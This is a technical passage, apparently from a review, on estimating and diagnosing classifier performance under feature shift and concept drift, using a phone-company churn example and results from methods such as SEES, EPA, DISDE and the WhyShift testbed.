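Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow for some concept drift. They describe a model that predicts which customers will leave. Two years after launch, the share who leave has risen in some US states and fallen in others, but the other features have kept the same distribution among customers with the same state and outcome. They call this sparse joint shift. If I is a small set of shifting features and R is the rest, the assumption is

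Pₛ(X_R | X_I, Y) = Pₜ(X_R | X_I, Y)

Label shift is the special case in which I is empty. Pure feature shift is also included if only a few features drive it.

The features in R can show how the labels have changed. Suppose that in one state 60% of the customers who leave call the help line first, compared with 10% of those who stay. When 10% of customers leave, 15% call. If 25% of customers now call, and the calling rates within the two groups have not changed, the share who leave must have risen to 30%. The accuracy of predicting that everybody stays has therefore fallen from 90% to 70% in that state, and the company can work this out before any outcomes arrive.

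Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, estimates performance without new labels when nobody knows which features are shifting. It looks for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and that make the old inputs resemble the new ones, then applies them to the old losses. Unlike importance weights, these weights can differ between two old customers with the same inputs but different outcomes.

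The method needs features that distinguish the classes. If customers who leave and those who stay were equally likely to call, the number of calls would not help estimate how many leave. Chen and colleagues prove that the target distribution is identifiable if, for every set of features that might be shifting, the remaining features have linearly independent distributions across the classes. This can fail when more than half of the features may shift. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) gives a more general theorem, whose condition rules out cases where the shifting features carry all the information about the label.

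The assumption can also be false without the company noticing. For example, a network fault that made satisfied customers call more often would look like a rise in departures. In the earlier concept drift example, the inputs do not change, so SEES would make no correction and the estimate would stay at 90%.

### Tests from 2026

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, EPA, that reweights old records without estimating a density ratio. EPA divides each feature and the model's prediction into ten bins. It then keeps the weights as equal as possible while making the weighted share of old records in each bin match the target. This is close to the raking that Brenning and Suesse used for maps, but EPA also matches the model's prediction.

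The theory behind EPA assumes that a single model could do well on both source and target. If the reweighted data match the target closely enough, the estimate is off by at most the smallest total error that any one model can have on source and target combined. The noisier the outcomes are for given inputs, the weaker this guarantee is. After the phone company's campaign, the best model using the type of contract is wrong for 25% of customers in each dataset, so the guarantee allows the reweighted estimate to be off by 50 percentage points, even though it is exactly right.

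Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA on tabular data with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They created 292 shifts by splitting three datasets on one feature at a time and removing all but a tenth of one group from the source. These are pure feature shifts because the split depends only on a recorded input, and the remaining tenth means that the source and target overlap. In a second set of tests, they also changed the share of positive labels, to 20% in the source and 50% in the target. In a third, they used US census data from different states and years to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

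Error here means the average gap between a model's predicted probability and the true label. The table shows how far the estimates were, on average, from the true target error for shifts that made the model considerably worse. The domain classifier supplies ordinary importance weights.

| Kind of shift | Rise in the model's error | EPA | SEES (continuous version) | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
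| Pure feature shift | 0.106 to 0.211 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| One feature and the labels | 0.272 to 0.336 | 0.064 | 0.222 | 0.249 |
| Census, state and year | 0.240 to 0.338 | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.167 |

All three methods worked well under pure feature shift, and for smaller harmful shifts SEES was slightly more accurate than EPA (an error of 0.012 against 0.014). When the labels shifted too, EPA's error was about seven times as large, but still much smaller than the errors of the other two methods. This is surprising because EPA's weights depend only on the inputs, while these tests satisfy the assumption behind SEES. Meeting that assumption is evidently not enough to ensure a good estimate from a finite sample.

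They also counted how often each method correctly warned that a model had become worse. Under pure feature shift, EPA caught 77% of the harmful shifts and gave a false alarm for 6% of the harmless ones. The domain classifier caught 76% and gave a false alarm for 17%. Every shift in the other two sets of tests was harmful, so no method could give a false alarm there.

MOVAL, a medical imaging tool, relies on calibration instead of weights. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust the confidence scores separately for each predicted class, because a single adjustment for all classes tends to leave the model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They then average the results of three estimators.

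MOVAL was tested on six tasks, in 6,572 settings in total. On the three classification tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its estimates of the F1 score were much less accurate, off by 14.8 points, compared with 20.6 for the existing method. For outlining structures in three-dimensional scans, the error in the estimated F1 score fell from 16.1 points to 7.7 with MOVAL.

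Of the 197 shifts in the classification tests, 190 were artificial corruptions of small photographs, such as added noise. The other seven were collections of skin images from institutions that had not supplied the training data. On these, MOVAL's estimates were off by 3.9 points on average, and those of a standard version of ATC by 8.3. That is encouraging, but seven datasets are few, and MOVAL's error varied between them by almost as much as its average. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues also used different combinations of estimators for different tasks, so a new user may not see the same gain.

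They say that MOVAL's "validity depends on the shift type." They designed it for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. For best results, they ask users to make sure that the labelling criteria have not changed and that the patients come from a similar population. The second condition excludes some pure feature shifts, such as the change of population in the phone company's campaign, even though importance weighting handles that shift exactly.

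*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, a method that combines an image classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, and uses the result in place of the missing labels. FRAP then sets a threshold on the agreement between the classifier and these substitute labels, in the same way as ATC. This can help when CLIP recognises images that the classifier gets wrong, but it still assumes that a threshold set on the source works on the target.

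Li, Zhao and colleagues compared FRAP with other estimators on 18 groups of tests drawn from ten image datasets. FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the next best method, which compares distributions of confidence, about 8.5 for ATC and 12.3 for average confidence. FRAP was best in only six of the 18 groups. When they replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. CLIP's predictions therefore improve the estimates somewhat, but much of FRAP's accuracy comes from the classifier's own scores and the threshold.

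The results also show that an estimator's accuracy depends heavily on the model it is applied to. On handwritten digits, ATC was off by 2.4 to 3.5 points in the experiments of Garg and colleagues, and average confidence by 14.8 after temperature scaling. In the FRAP experiments, ATC was off by 10 to 14 points and average confidence by only 2. The two groups used different networks, and Li, Zhao and colleagues included networks from several stages of training. A good average on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work for a particular model. These tests also don't isolate pure feature shift. The paper says it addresses covariate shift, but it requires only that the set of classes stay the same.

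### When is a conditional estimate worth having?

The main argument for these tools is that without them there is often no current estimate at all. Amoukou and colleagues give the examples of medical diagnosis and credit scoring, where models predict future outcomes and so labels cannot be available immediately. The day after its campaign, the phone company can say that the model's accuracy is 75% if customers with each type of contract still behave as before, which is more useful than last year's figure of 90%.

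The argument is sound as long as the estimate is reported with its condition, that the relationship between features and labels has not changed. If that relationship has changed, the estimate can be further from the true accuracy than the old score was. Suppose the share of customers on annual contracts rises from 80% to 90%, while the share of those customers who leave rises from 5% to 23%. Reweighting raises the estimated accuracy from 90% to 92.5%, so the company would think its model had improved when its true accuracy had fallen to 76.3%.

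A user therefore needs a reason from outside the unlabelled data to believe the assumption. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) states that label-free estimation is feasible only with additional constraints. The usual constraint is that P(Y|X) has not changed, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most studies make strong assumptions about where a change originates. For example, an advertising campaign that brings in more monthly customers makes a stable P(Y|X) plausible, but a rival's special offer to those customers does not.

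Before any new labels arrive, the user can also look for new cases that have no counterpart in the old data, since every method here is unreliable for them. Another check is to apply two estimators with different assumptions. A gap such as 85% against 45% shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of estimator. A company with several years of records can go back to an earlier month, estimate accuracy as if the outcomes were still unknown, and compare the estimate with the actual accuracy. This tests the estimator on the company's own model, but only for the kinds of change that have already occurred.

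Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend a manual review or extra labels when the estimated performance falls below an acceptable level, when different confidence scores disagree, or when the estimated share of each class moves far from its old value. These triggers are sensible, but they all depend on the model's outputs for the new cases, so a concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged would set off none of them. For severe shifts, Li and colleagues also recommend checking the calibration on a small labelled sample. It would be safer to do this at regular intervals, even when nothing looks wrong.

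Once outcomes begin to arrive, the company can test its estimate against them. But an ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every day, will almost certainly give a false alarm at some point in a year, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains. The paper proposes PITMonitor, which checks calibration as each label arrives and limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

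## How can one tell which kind of change has happened?

When accuracy falls from 90% to about 75%, the phone company needs to know why, because its old outcomes are still valid after the campaign but misleading after the concept drift. It can look for evidence in the inputs, the model's errors, and the outcomes of customers with similar inputs.

### Comparing the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. It can detect feature shift without labels by comparing last year's inputs with this month's. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) surveys many versions. Some compare one input at a time, so they can miss a change in how the inputs are correlated. Others train a classifier to predict whether a record is old or new. If the classifier does better than chance on records not used in training,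 the inputs have changed.

After the campaign, such a classifier could label every monthly customer new and every annual customer old. With equal numbers of old and new customers, it would be right 80% of the time. After the concept drift, it would be right half the time, no better than chance, so the company would find no sign of the change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated data streams, where a change in how the target arises can lower accuracy while the inputs keep their distribution.

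A positive result doesn't show that the model has become worse. With a million old and a million new customers, a test would easily detect a rise in the share of monthly contracts from 20% to 20.2%, even though this lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. A shift towards annual contracts would also trigger the test, although it raises accuracy. Some positive results are meaningless. Oda (2026) warns in *What Changed?* that an input that always increases with time, such as a running customer number, separates any two periods even if nothing else has changed.

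### Watching the errors

Once outcomes arrive, the company can track the model's error rate. Detectors such as DDM and ADWIN do this automatically and raise an alarm when the rate changes by more than chance would explain. A rising error rate is direct evidence of harm, but it doesn't show the cause.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, tested eight kinds of model on eleven datasets in which they could change P(X) and P(Y|X) separately. Either change alone significantly reduced accuracy in every case except for two linear models on one dataset, where the effect of pure feature shift was inconclusive.

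They also proved that retraining helps if and only if the old model's error has risen. This requires enough data, and the lowest error that any model of the chosen kind can reach must be the same before and after the change.

The phone company's campaign breaks this condition, because the lowest possible error using the type of contract rises from 10% to 25%. The higher error rate sets off an alarm, but retraining doesn't reduce it. Retraining can also help when there is no alarm. Suppose monthly customers fall to a tenth of the total and 80% of them now leave, while only 2% of annual customers do. Predicting that everybody stays is now wrong for 9.8% of customers, slightly fewer than before, so there is no alarm. A retrained model would predict that monthly customers leave, and be wrong for only 3.8%.

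Knowing that a change is pure feature shift isn't enough to decide whether to retrain. In an example from Hinder and colleagues, the class depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. The first input is always negative in one period and always positive in the next. P(Y|X) never changes, but a linear classifier has to reverse its predictions. A sufficiently flexible model could learn the whole pattern and keep it. In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's loss, the need to adapt it and concept drift "rather vague", because it depends heavily on the kind of model and the setting.

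Oda compared detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples, running each kind of stream ten times. Some streams changed halfway through and others never changed. A detector that used only the inputs found the pure feature shift within 1,000 examples but missed every concept drift. The detectors that tracked errors also raised alarms under pure feature shift, and a team would normally respond to those alarms by retraining. One of these detectors, DDM, raised alarms at its default settings in 80% of the streams that never changed.

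### Testing the relation itself

To find out whether P(Y|X) has changed, the company has to compare outcomes among customers with the same inputs. This is easy when the only input is the type of contract. Suppose 5% of 800 old customers on annual contracts left, compared with 23% of 240 new ones. The 18-point difference is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

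An ordinary two-sample test on inputs and outcomes together cannot tell the two kinds of change apart. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out that such a test may reject equality only because the inputs differ. The campaign would cause such a rejection even though neither kind of customer behaves differently.

With continuous inputs, such as the exact monthly bill, hardly any two customers are alike. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove a limit on what a test can detect when both inputs and outcomes are continuous. If the test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% whenever P(Y|X) is the same in both periods, however complicated the relation is, then it can detect any particular change in P(Y|X) at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

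The problem is that a sufficiently irregular relation, the same in both periods, could also have produced the observed outcomes. A useful test therefore needs an extra assumption, for instance that customers with similar bills behave similarly. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to build one:

1. Let Z record which period a customer comes from, and test whether Y is independent of Z given X. One such test predicts Y from X and Z from X, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.
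2. Use importance weights to make the inputs of one sample match those of the other, then apply an ordinary two-sample test to the inputs and outcomes together.

The first requires a conditional independence test that works for the data, and the second requires accurate weights. Both need labels from both periods, and Lee and colleagues assume that the same inputs can occur in each. If there were no prepaid customers last year, for example, no test could show whether they behave differently now.

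A negative result is weak evidence when there are few new labels. If the share of annual customers who leave rose only from 5% to 8%, accuracy would fall by 2.4 points, but a test with the same 800 old and 240 new customers would detect the change only about a third of the time. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) concludes only that methods for pure feature shift "may be plausible" if the test finds no difference. A confidence interval for the difference would be more useful to the company, because it shows how large a change is still consistent with the data.

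Oda combines an input test and a conditional test in one monitor. It trains one classifier to guess a record's period from the inputs, and another to guess it from the inputs and the outcome. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another,

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The first term on the right measures how much information the inputs give about the period, and the second measures how much the outcome adds. If P(Y|X) has not changed, the second term is zero. With equal numbers of old and new customers and natural logarithms, the first and second terms are 0.193 and 0 after the phone company's campaign, and 0 and 0.029 after the concept drift. The concept drift is much harder to detect, although it lowers accuracy by almost as much as the campaign does.

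The two terms add up to at most ln 2 (0.693), the information needed to identify the period with certainty. If the inputs alone almost identify the period, the outcome can add very little, so a second term near zero is not evidence of a stable relation. In that case, the monitor labels the two periods "incomparable" instead of labeling the change a pure feature shift.

In 40 runs on the artificial streams, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and named the right kind of change every time. With so few runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 9%. The monitor was slow, taking 500 to 1,650 examples to respond. Delaying the labels by 1,000 examples delayed the detection of concept drift by the same amount.

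Oda then measured how much the diagnosis helped. Retraining after each alarm, which took 2,000 labels, raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% on one concept-drift stream and from 60.4% to 86.2% on the other. After the pure feature shift, it raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%, so keeping the old model saved the labels with little loss of accuracy. Oda also says that needless retraining can worsen calibration, but measured only accuracy and labels in this experiment. The saving also depends on the old model still being right for each input, which a misspecified model may not be.

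### Splitting the change in loss

When both kinds of change happen together, Oda's monitor reports concept drift whenever it detects a change in the relation, but it doesn't show the company how much of the lost accuracy each change explains. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses this with a method called DISDE, which splits the change in loss into three terms. DISDE needs labelled data from both source and target, but it works even when the target sample is too small to train a new model.

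The conditional loss r(x) can be compared between source and target only for inputs that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared input distribution, which is dense where both the source and the target are dense:

m(x) ∝ pₛ(x) pₜ(x) / [pₛ(x) + pₜ(x)]

They then move from source to target in three steps:

Rₜ − Rₛ = (Eₘ[rₛ(X)] − Eₛ[rₛ(X)]) + Eₘ[rₜ(X) − rₛ(X)] + (Eₜ[rₜ(X)] − Eₘ[rₜ(X)])

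The first term is the change in risk when the inputs move from the source distribution to the shared one under the old relation. The middle term is the change in risk when the old relation is replaced by the new one and the inputs keep the shared distribution. The last term is the change in risk when the inputs move from the shared distribution to the target one under the new relation. The intermediate risks cancel, so the terms add up to the whole change in risk.

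The estimation works as follows:

1. Average the model's losses on labelled source records that it was not trained on, and on labelled target records. This gives Rₛ and Rₜ.
2. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.
3. Weight each source record by the classifier's probability that it comes from the target, and each target record by the probability that it comes from the source. If the two samples differ in size, correct the weights for this.
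4. Use the weights to average the losses in each sample, dividing by the sum of the weights. This gives the model's loss on the shared inputs under the old relation and under the new one.
5. Subtract neighbouring values to get the three terms.

With samples of equal size, these weights lie between 0 and 1, so a rare record can't receive the huge weight that importance weighting can give it.

In the earlier case where the campaign reverses the mix of contracts and a rival draws away 45% of monthly customers instead of 30%, the model's error rises from 10% to 37%. The shared distribution is half annual and half monthly, and the error on it is 17.5% under the old relation and 25% under the new one. The three terms are therefore 7.5, 7.5 and 12 points, which add up to the 27-point rise.

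The 7.5 points in the middle term depend on the mix of contracts used to measure the change in behaviour, which adds 3 points to the error on the old mix and 12 on the new one. The rival's offer increases the error more when there are more monthly customers, so there is no single correct way to divide the loss. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable shared distributions led to much the same conclusions in their experiments, but the exact split still depends on which one is chosen.

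Their main example is a model that uses census data to predict whether people have a job. They trained it in West Virginia without education as an input, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. They also trained models on groups that were too young. The table gives the three terms in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

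| Training data and target | Inputs, source to shared | Relation | Inputs, shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 (0.66) | 6.29 (0.97) | 1.35 (0.68) |
| Only people aged 25 or under, to everyone | 0.23 (0.38) | −0.01 (0.43) | 17.21 (0.33) |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, to everyone | 2.03 (0.79) | 0.27 (0.97) | 5.15 (0.64) |

For Maryland, about three-quarters of the loss in accuracy comes from a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. That suggests looking for a missing input. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. When the training data contained too many young people, reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. If the data contained only young people, however, the remedy was to collect data on older people.

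The examples are a fair check of the method, because Cai and colleagues knew the cause of each shift. But the second row also shows a limit, because the training data include nobody over 25 and so give no old relation for older people to compare with the new one. DISDE counts all of their extra loss as feature shift by definition, and would do so even if the relation for older people were completely different. If source and target share no inputs, the decomposition isn't valid. It also works only for losses that can be averaged over cases, so it can't split a fall in the F1 score.

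### When the records change and the customers don't

These comparisons all use inputs as the company records them, so a fault in the records can look like a change in the customers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Joran Leest and colleagues, studies this problem for a music streaming service that wants to predict which users will cancel. The service counts each user's recent activity by joining a table of users to a table of events. If the join fails because the identifiers don't match, the service may record zero activity for someone who listens every day.

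Leest and colleagues simulated three changes. In the first, they increased the share of users who were genuinely less active. In the second, they set the activity of a random half of the records to zero, as a failed join might. In the third, they did both. They then compared three ways to estimate the model's new F1 score without new labels. The table shows each estimate's average distance from the true score over 30 draws.

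| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when the users had changed, but worse than assuming no change when the join had failed. Optimal transport showed the opposite pattern. It pairs new records with old ones so that the inputs move as little as possible, then gives each new record its partner's label. This estimator comes from *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, which assumes that the shift alters the inputs but leaves each case's label nearly unchanged, as dirt on a camera lens would. When both changes happened together, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the three.

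To see why the failed join misleads importance weighting, let X be a customer's true inputs and X* the recorded ones. If the fault doesn't depend on the outcome once X is known, then

P(Y | X* = x*) = Σₓ P(Y | X = x) P(X = x | X* = x*)

The first factor in the sum describes how customers behave, which the fault does not affect. But the fault changes the second factor, which describes which customers a given record represents, so the recorded relation changes even though the true one is stable.

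Suppose that 10% of the phone company's customers made no calls last month, and that 60% of these leave, compared with 5% of the rest. A model that predicts that customers with no calls will leave and the others will stay is right 91.5% of the time. Then a join fails for a random half of the customers, and the pipeline records no calls for them. The share of customers with no recorded calls rises from 10% to 55%, but most of them did make calls, so only 15% of this group leave. The model's accuracy falls to 51%.

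Importance weighting assumes that 60% of the group still leave, and estimates an accuracy of about 76%. That would be correct if 55% of customers had really stopped calling. Optimal transport would give 51% in either case, because it keeps the old outcomes of the customers whose records have moved to zero. The recorded inputs are the same in both situations, so the company can't use them to choose between 76% and 51%.

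Information about the pipeline can show which kind of change has happened. A system can record whether each join succeeded, when a feature was last updated, or which version of the code produced it. Leest and colleagues use such records to reproduce the observed faults in old labelled data. They then reweight the old data to match the new population, using only inputs that the faults have not affected, and score the model on the result.

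They tested this with simulated faults in real datasets where the population also differed between old and new data. With missing-data faults in the streaming data, the combined method's average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. It also did better than both methods in most other tests. One exception was the F1 score of a model that predicts loan defaults, where assuming no change was slightly better when data were missing (0.029 against 0.034).

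The method can also estimate how much a repair would help. In one simulated week, the join that supplied user profiles failed for many records, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting a changed table of payment types would have helped most, so the size of an input shift was a poor guide to which fault mattered. In another week, updating stale activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because recall would have fallen more than precision rose.

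These results show what is possible with good records of the pipeline, but real incidents may be harder. In the main tests, the method was given the faults that were present. In the streaming example, it missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, in a week when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. One possibility is concept drift among the users, which the method cannot detect without labels.

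If customers have really stopped calling, the company may need to retrain or recalibrate its model. If the join has failed, it should repair the join instead. Retraining on the faulty records would teach the model that recorded inactivity means little, which would no longer be true after the repair.

### The same event under different descriptions

A change in P(Y|X) can come from leaving out an input, as when the phone company doesn't record the type of contract. It can also come from how an input is recorded, as with the failed join. What kind of change the failed join causes depends on which inputs are considered. Nothing has changed in the customers' true inputs and outcomes. With the recorded number of calls as the input, there is both feature shift and concept drift. If the company also gives the model an indicator of whether the join failed, there is pure feature shift, because customers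 whose join failed leave at the average rate of 10.5%, those with a genuine zero still leave at 60%, and only the proportions have changed.

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proves a general version of this for source and target data that differ only in how values go missing. If the data include indicators of which values are missing, the problem reduces to pure feature shift. Without the indicators, P(Y|X) changes for the recorded inputs when values go missing completely at random, and the best linear model for the source can do arbitrarily worse on the target than always predicting the average. Even with the indicator recorded, importance weighting would not work if no join had ever failed in the old data, because the company would have no outcomes for such records to reweight.

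Whether a change appears as feature shift or concept drift also depends on how the model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They used each network's learned features as X, rather than the pixels. For an ordinary network, the two input terms accounted for 7.4 points of lost accuracy and the relation term for almost none. The second network had been trained to find features that look alike in old and new images. Its input terms accounted for only 1.7 points, but its relation term accounted for 5.3. Most of the apparent feature shift had gone, yet the second network was no more accurate on the new images than the first.

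## How often does feature shift occur alone in real data?

In the real tabular datasets that researchers have examined most closely, feature shift seldom explains most of a large drop in accuracy. The main evidence comes from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the WhyShift testbed.

The first version used five datasets. Three come from US census surveys and are used to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has changed address in the past year, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of US road accidents and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues trained models on data from one place or year and tested them on data from others, comparing 22 learning algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations. To find what caused each change in loss, they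 used DISDE to split it into input terms and a relation term for the best XGBoost model on each pair of source and target.

Among pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, concept drift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. In about one pair in six, then, concept drift accounted for between 50% and 60% of the loss, and feature shift for nearly as much.

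The number of pairs behind these percentages is unclear. The paper gives it as 169, but that appears to be the number of natural pairs in the main settings, regardless of their loss (50 targets for each of the three census tasks, 13 for accidents, three cities and three other years). A share of 87.2% is also impossible with 169 pairs, because 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. The only totals up to 169 that could produce both percentages are 47, 94 and 141. The paper's introduction also gives a lower figure, 80%, for pairs that owe their loss mainly to concept drift. Concept drift is clearly the main cause of loss in most of these pairs, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure than "at least four in five".

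The August 2025 revision, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, extends the testbed to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Concept drift is still the most common kind of shift in the testbed.

### Seven pairs in detail

The 2023 version gives figures for seven pairs. In the table, the points lost to changed inputs are the total loss minus the share that DISDE attributes to concept drift. R² measures how closely source and target accuracy follow a straight line across all the models tested on a pair, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

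| Task and change | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from concept drift | Points lost to changed inputs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0 | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 8.6 | 0.04 |
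| Public insurance, New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 11.2 | 0.84 |

Feature shift dominates only the last two. The insurance data from 2010 and 2017 are the one natural example, and even there concept drift accounts for some of the loss. Liu and colleagues had to construct a shift in which the change in inputs explained all of the loss. Using Californians from the income data, they drew 80% of the source sample and 20% of the target sample from people aged 25 or under. Since everyone lived in the same state, unrecorded economic conditions were much the same in both samples.

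Feature shift is much more common than feature shift alone, because it also occurs, and does harm, in pairs that count as concept drift. Changed inputs lowered performance by 8.6 points in the accident data, more than in the New York insurance data. A team that moved its model from California to Oregon would need to both correct for the new inputs and collect new outcomes.

The 8-point threshold also affects the count. It excludes the New York insurance pair, which lost only 6.4 points, and would exclude any feature shift that left accuracy unchanged or improved it. If pure feature shifts tend to reduce accuracy less than concept drift does, counting only large losses will make them look rarer than they are.

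### How far the figures can be generalised

These pairs are not a random sample of the models that companies and hospitals use. Most compare one US state with another, whereas the phone company trains its model on last year's customers and applies it to this year's in the same country. This is closer to the New York insurance data, the only setting in the 2023 version that follows one place over time. The inputs explained 87% of the loss there. One dataset can't show that shifts over time are usually feature shifts, but it is a reason not to apply the 87.2% figure to shifts over time.

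Liu and colleagues also built the testbed to include strong concept drift, which they thought existing benchmarks lacked. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, the slides for a talk on the project, Namkoong lists as an "initial conjecture" that concept drift is the more prominent kind of shift in practice. The results support this conjecture for the chosen data, but different data could have given a different share of each kind.

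The older benchmarks suggest as much. Liu and colleagues took five common tables, including census and health survey data, and trained a model on the largest demographic group in each, such as white men. They then tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women, and calculated the relative regret:

Relative regret = Rₜ(fₛ) / min_f Rₜ(f) − 1

Here fₛ is the model trained on the source, and the denominator is the lowest target risk that any model of the same class can reach. The regret was small in all five. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that P(Y|X) is largely the same across these groups. If so, feature shift may be the main change in many comparisons between groups within one population.

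But a small regret doesn't establish this. After the phone company's concept drift, the best prediction is still that everybody stays, so the old model's relative regret is zero even though its accuracy has fallen by 14.4 points.

The attribution splits the accuracy loss of one XGBoost model, and another model could lose accuracy on different cases. It also depends on how much the source and target inputs overlap. DISDE counts losses on inputs found only in the target as feature shift, so poor overlap would tend to lower the share attributed to concept drift and is unlikely to explain why that share is high in WhyShift.

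In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined many more pairs from the same three census tasks. They used each of 51 states or territories as the source and the other 50 as targets, giving 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. Using DISDE with XGBoost, they found that these shifts consist mainly of concept drift. The first study's result was therefore not due to an unusual choice of source states.

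This evidence is less independent than the number of pairs suggests. The data again come from the US census, and California alone appears in 100 of the 2,550 pairs for each task. Zeng and colleagues also don't give the share of pairs in which concept drift dominates. Their charts show the 500 pairs with the largest loss from concept drift for each task, and those pairs would show a lot of concept drift even if the other 2,050 had little.

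### Missing variables

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept drift is so common in tables because they leave out things that affect the outcome. They tested this on the shift from California data to Puerto Rico data. The relation between inputs and income had changed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. These jobs require good communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. The loss from concept drift fell substantially, and all 22 algorithms became more accurate on the Puerto Rico data.

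Adding the same variable did not significantly improve the model's transfer from California to South Dakota. An added input can repair the relation between inputs and outcome only if that input differs between the source and target data, so a team has to know something about the target to choose it.

A change in a missing variable can change both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. Suppose a rival has shops in some towns, and the phone company doesn't record which. In towns with a shop, half of the company's customers have monthly contracts, and 60% of those monthly customers leave. Elsewhere, 10% have monthly contracts, and 20% of those leave. If the share of customers who live near a shop rises from 20% to 60% while the rates within each kind of town stay the same, the overall share of monthly contracts rises from 18% to 34%, which is feature shift. The share of monthly customers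 who leave also rises, from 42% to 55%, which is concept drift.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, study this situation, which they call hidden confounding shift. With U for the unrecorded variable,

P(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X, U = u) P(U = u|X)

If U influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in P(U) will generally alter both P(X) and the second factor in the sum, which changes P(Y|X). Pure feature shift therefore requires a cause that affects the inputs and has no separate path to the outcome. Reddy and colleagues regard hidden confounding as unavoidable in practice. If so, pure feature shift is an idealisation for most tabular datasets.

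The argument is sound, but the measurements by Reddy and colleagues support it only weakly. For eight real datasets, they estimated the mutual information between the outcome and the environment (such as the state a record comes from), given the inputs. This quantity is zero if P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. Their estimates for seven of the datasets lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but for a yes-or-no outcome it cannot exceed 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. They also report that all the estimates differ significantly from zero, but a biased estimator would give that result even if P(Y|X) had not changed.

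Their other estimates allow a rough check. The information that inputs and outcome together give about the environment is the same whichever of the two one counts first, so

I(Y; E|X) = I(X; E|Y) + I(Y; E) − I(X; E)

where E is the environment. The three terms on the right imply values between 0.02 and 0.42 for the eight datasets. All are positive, as one would expect if concept drift were present in each, but in five of the eight they are smaller than the corresponding figure for feature shift. These numbers may be biased as well, so they can't settle which kind of change is larger.

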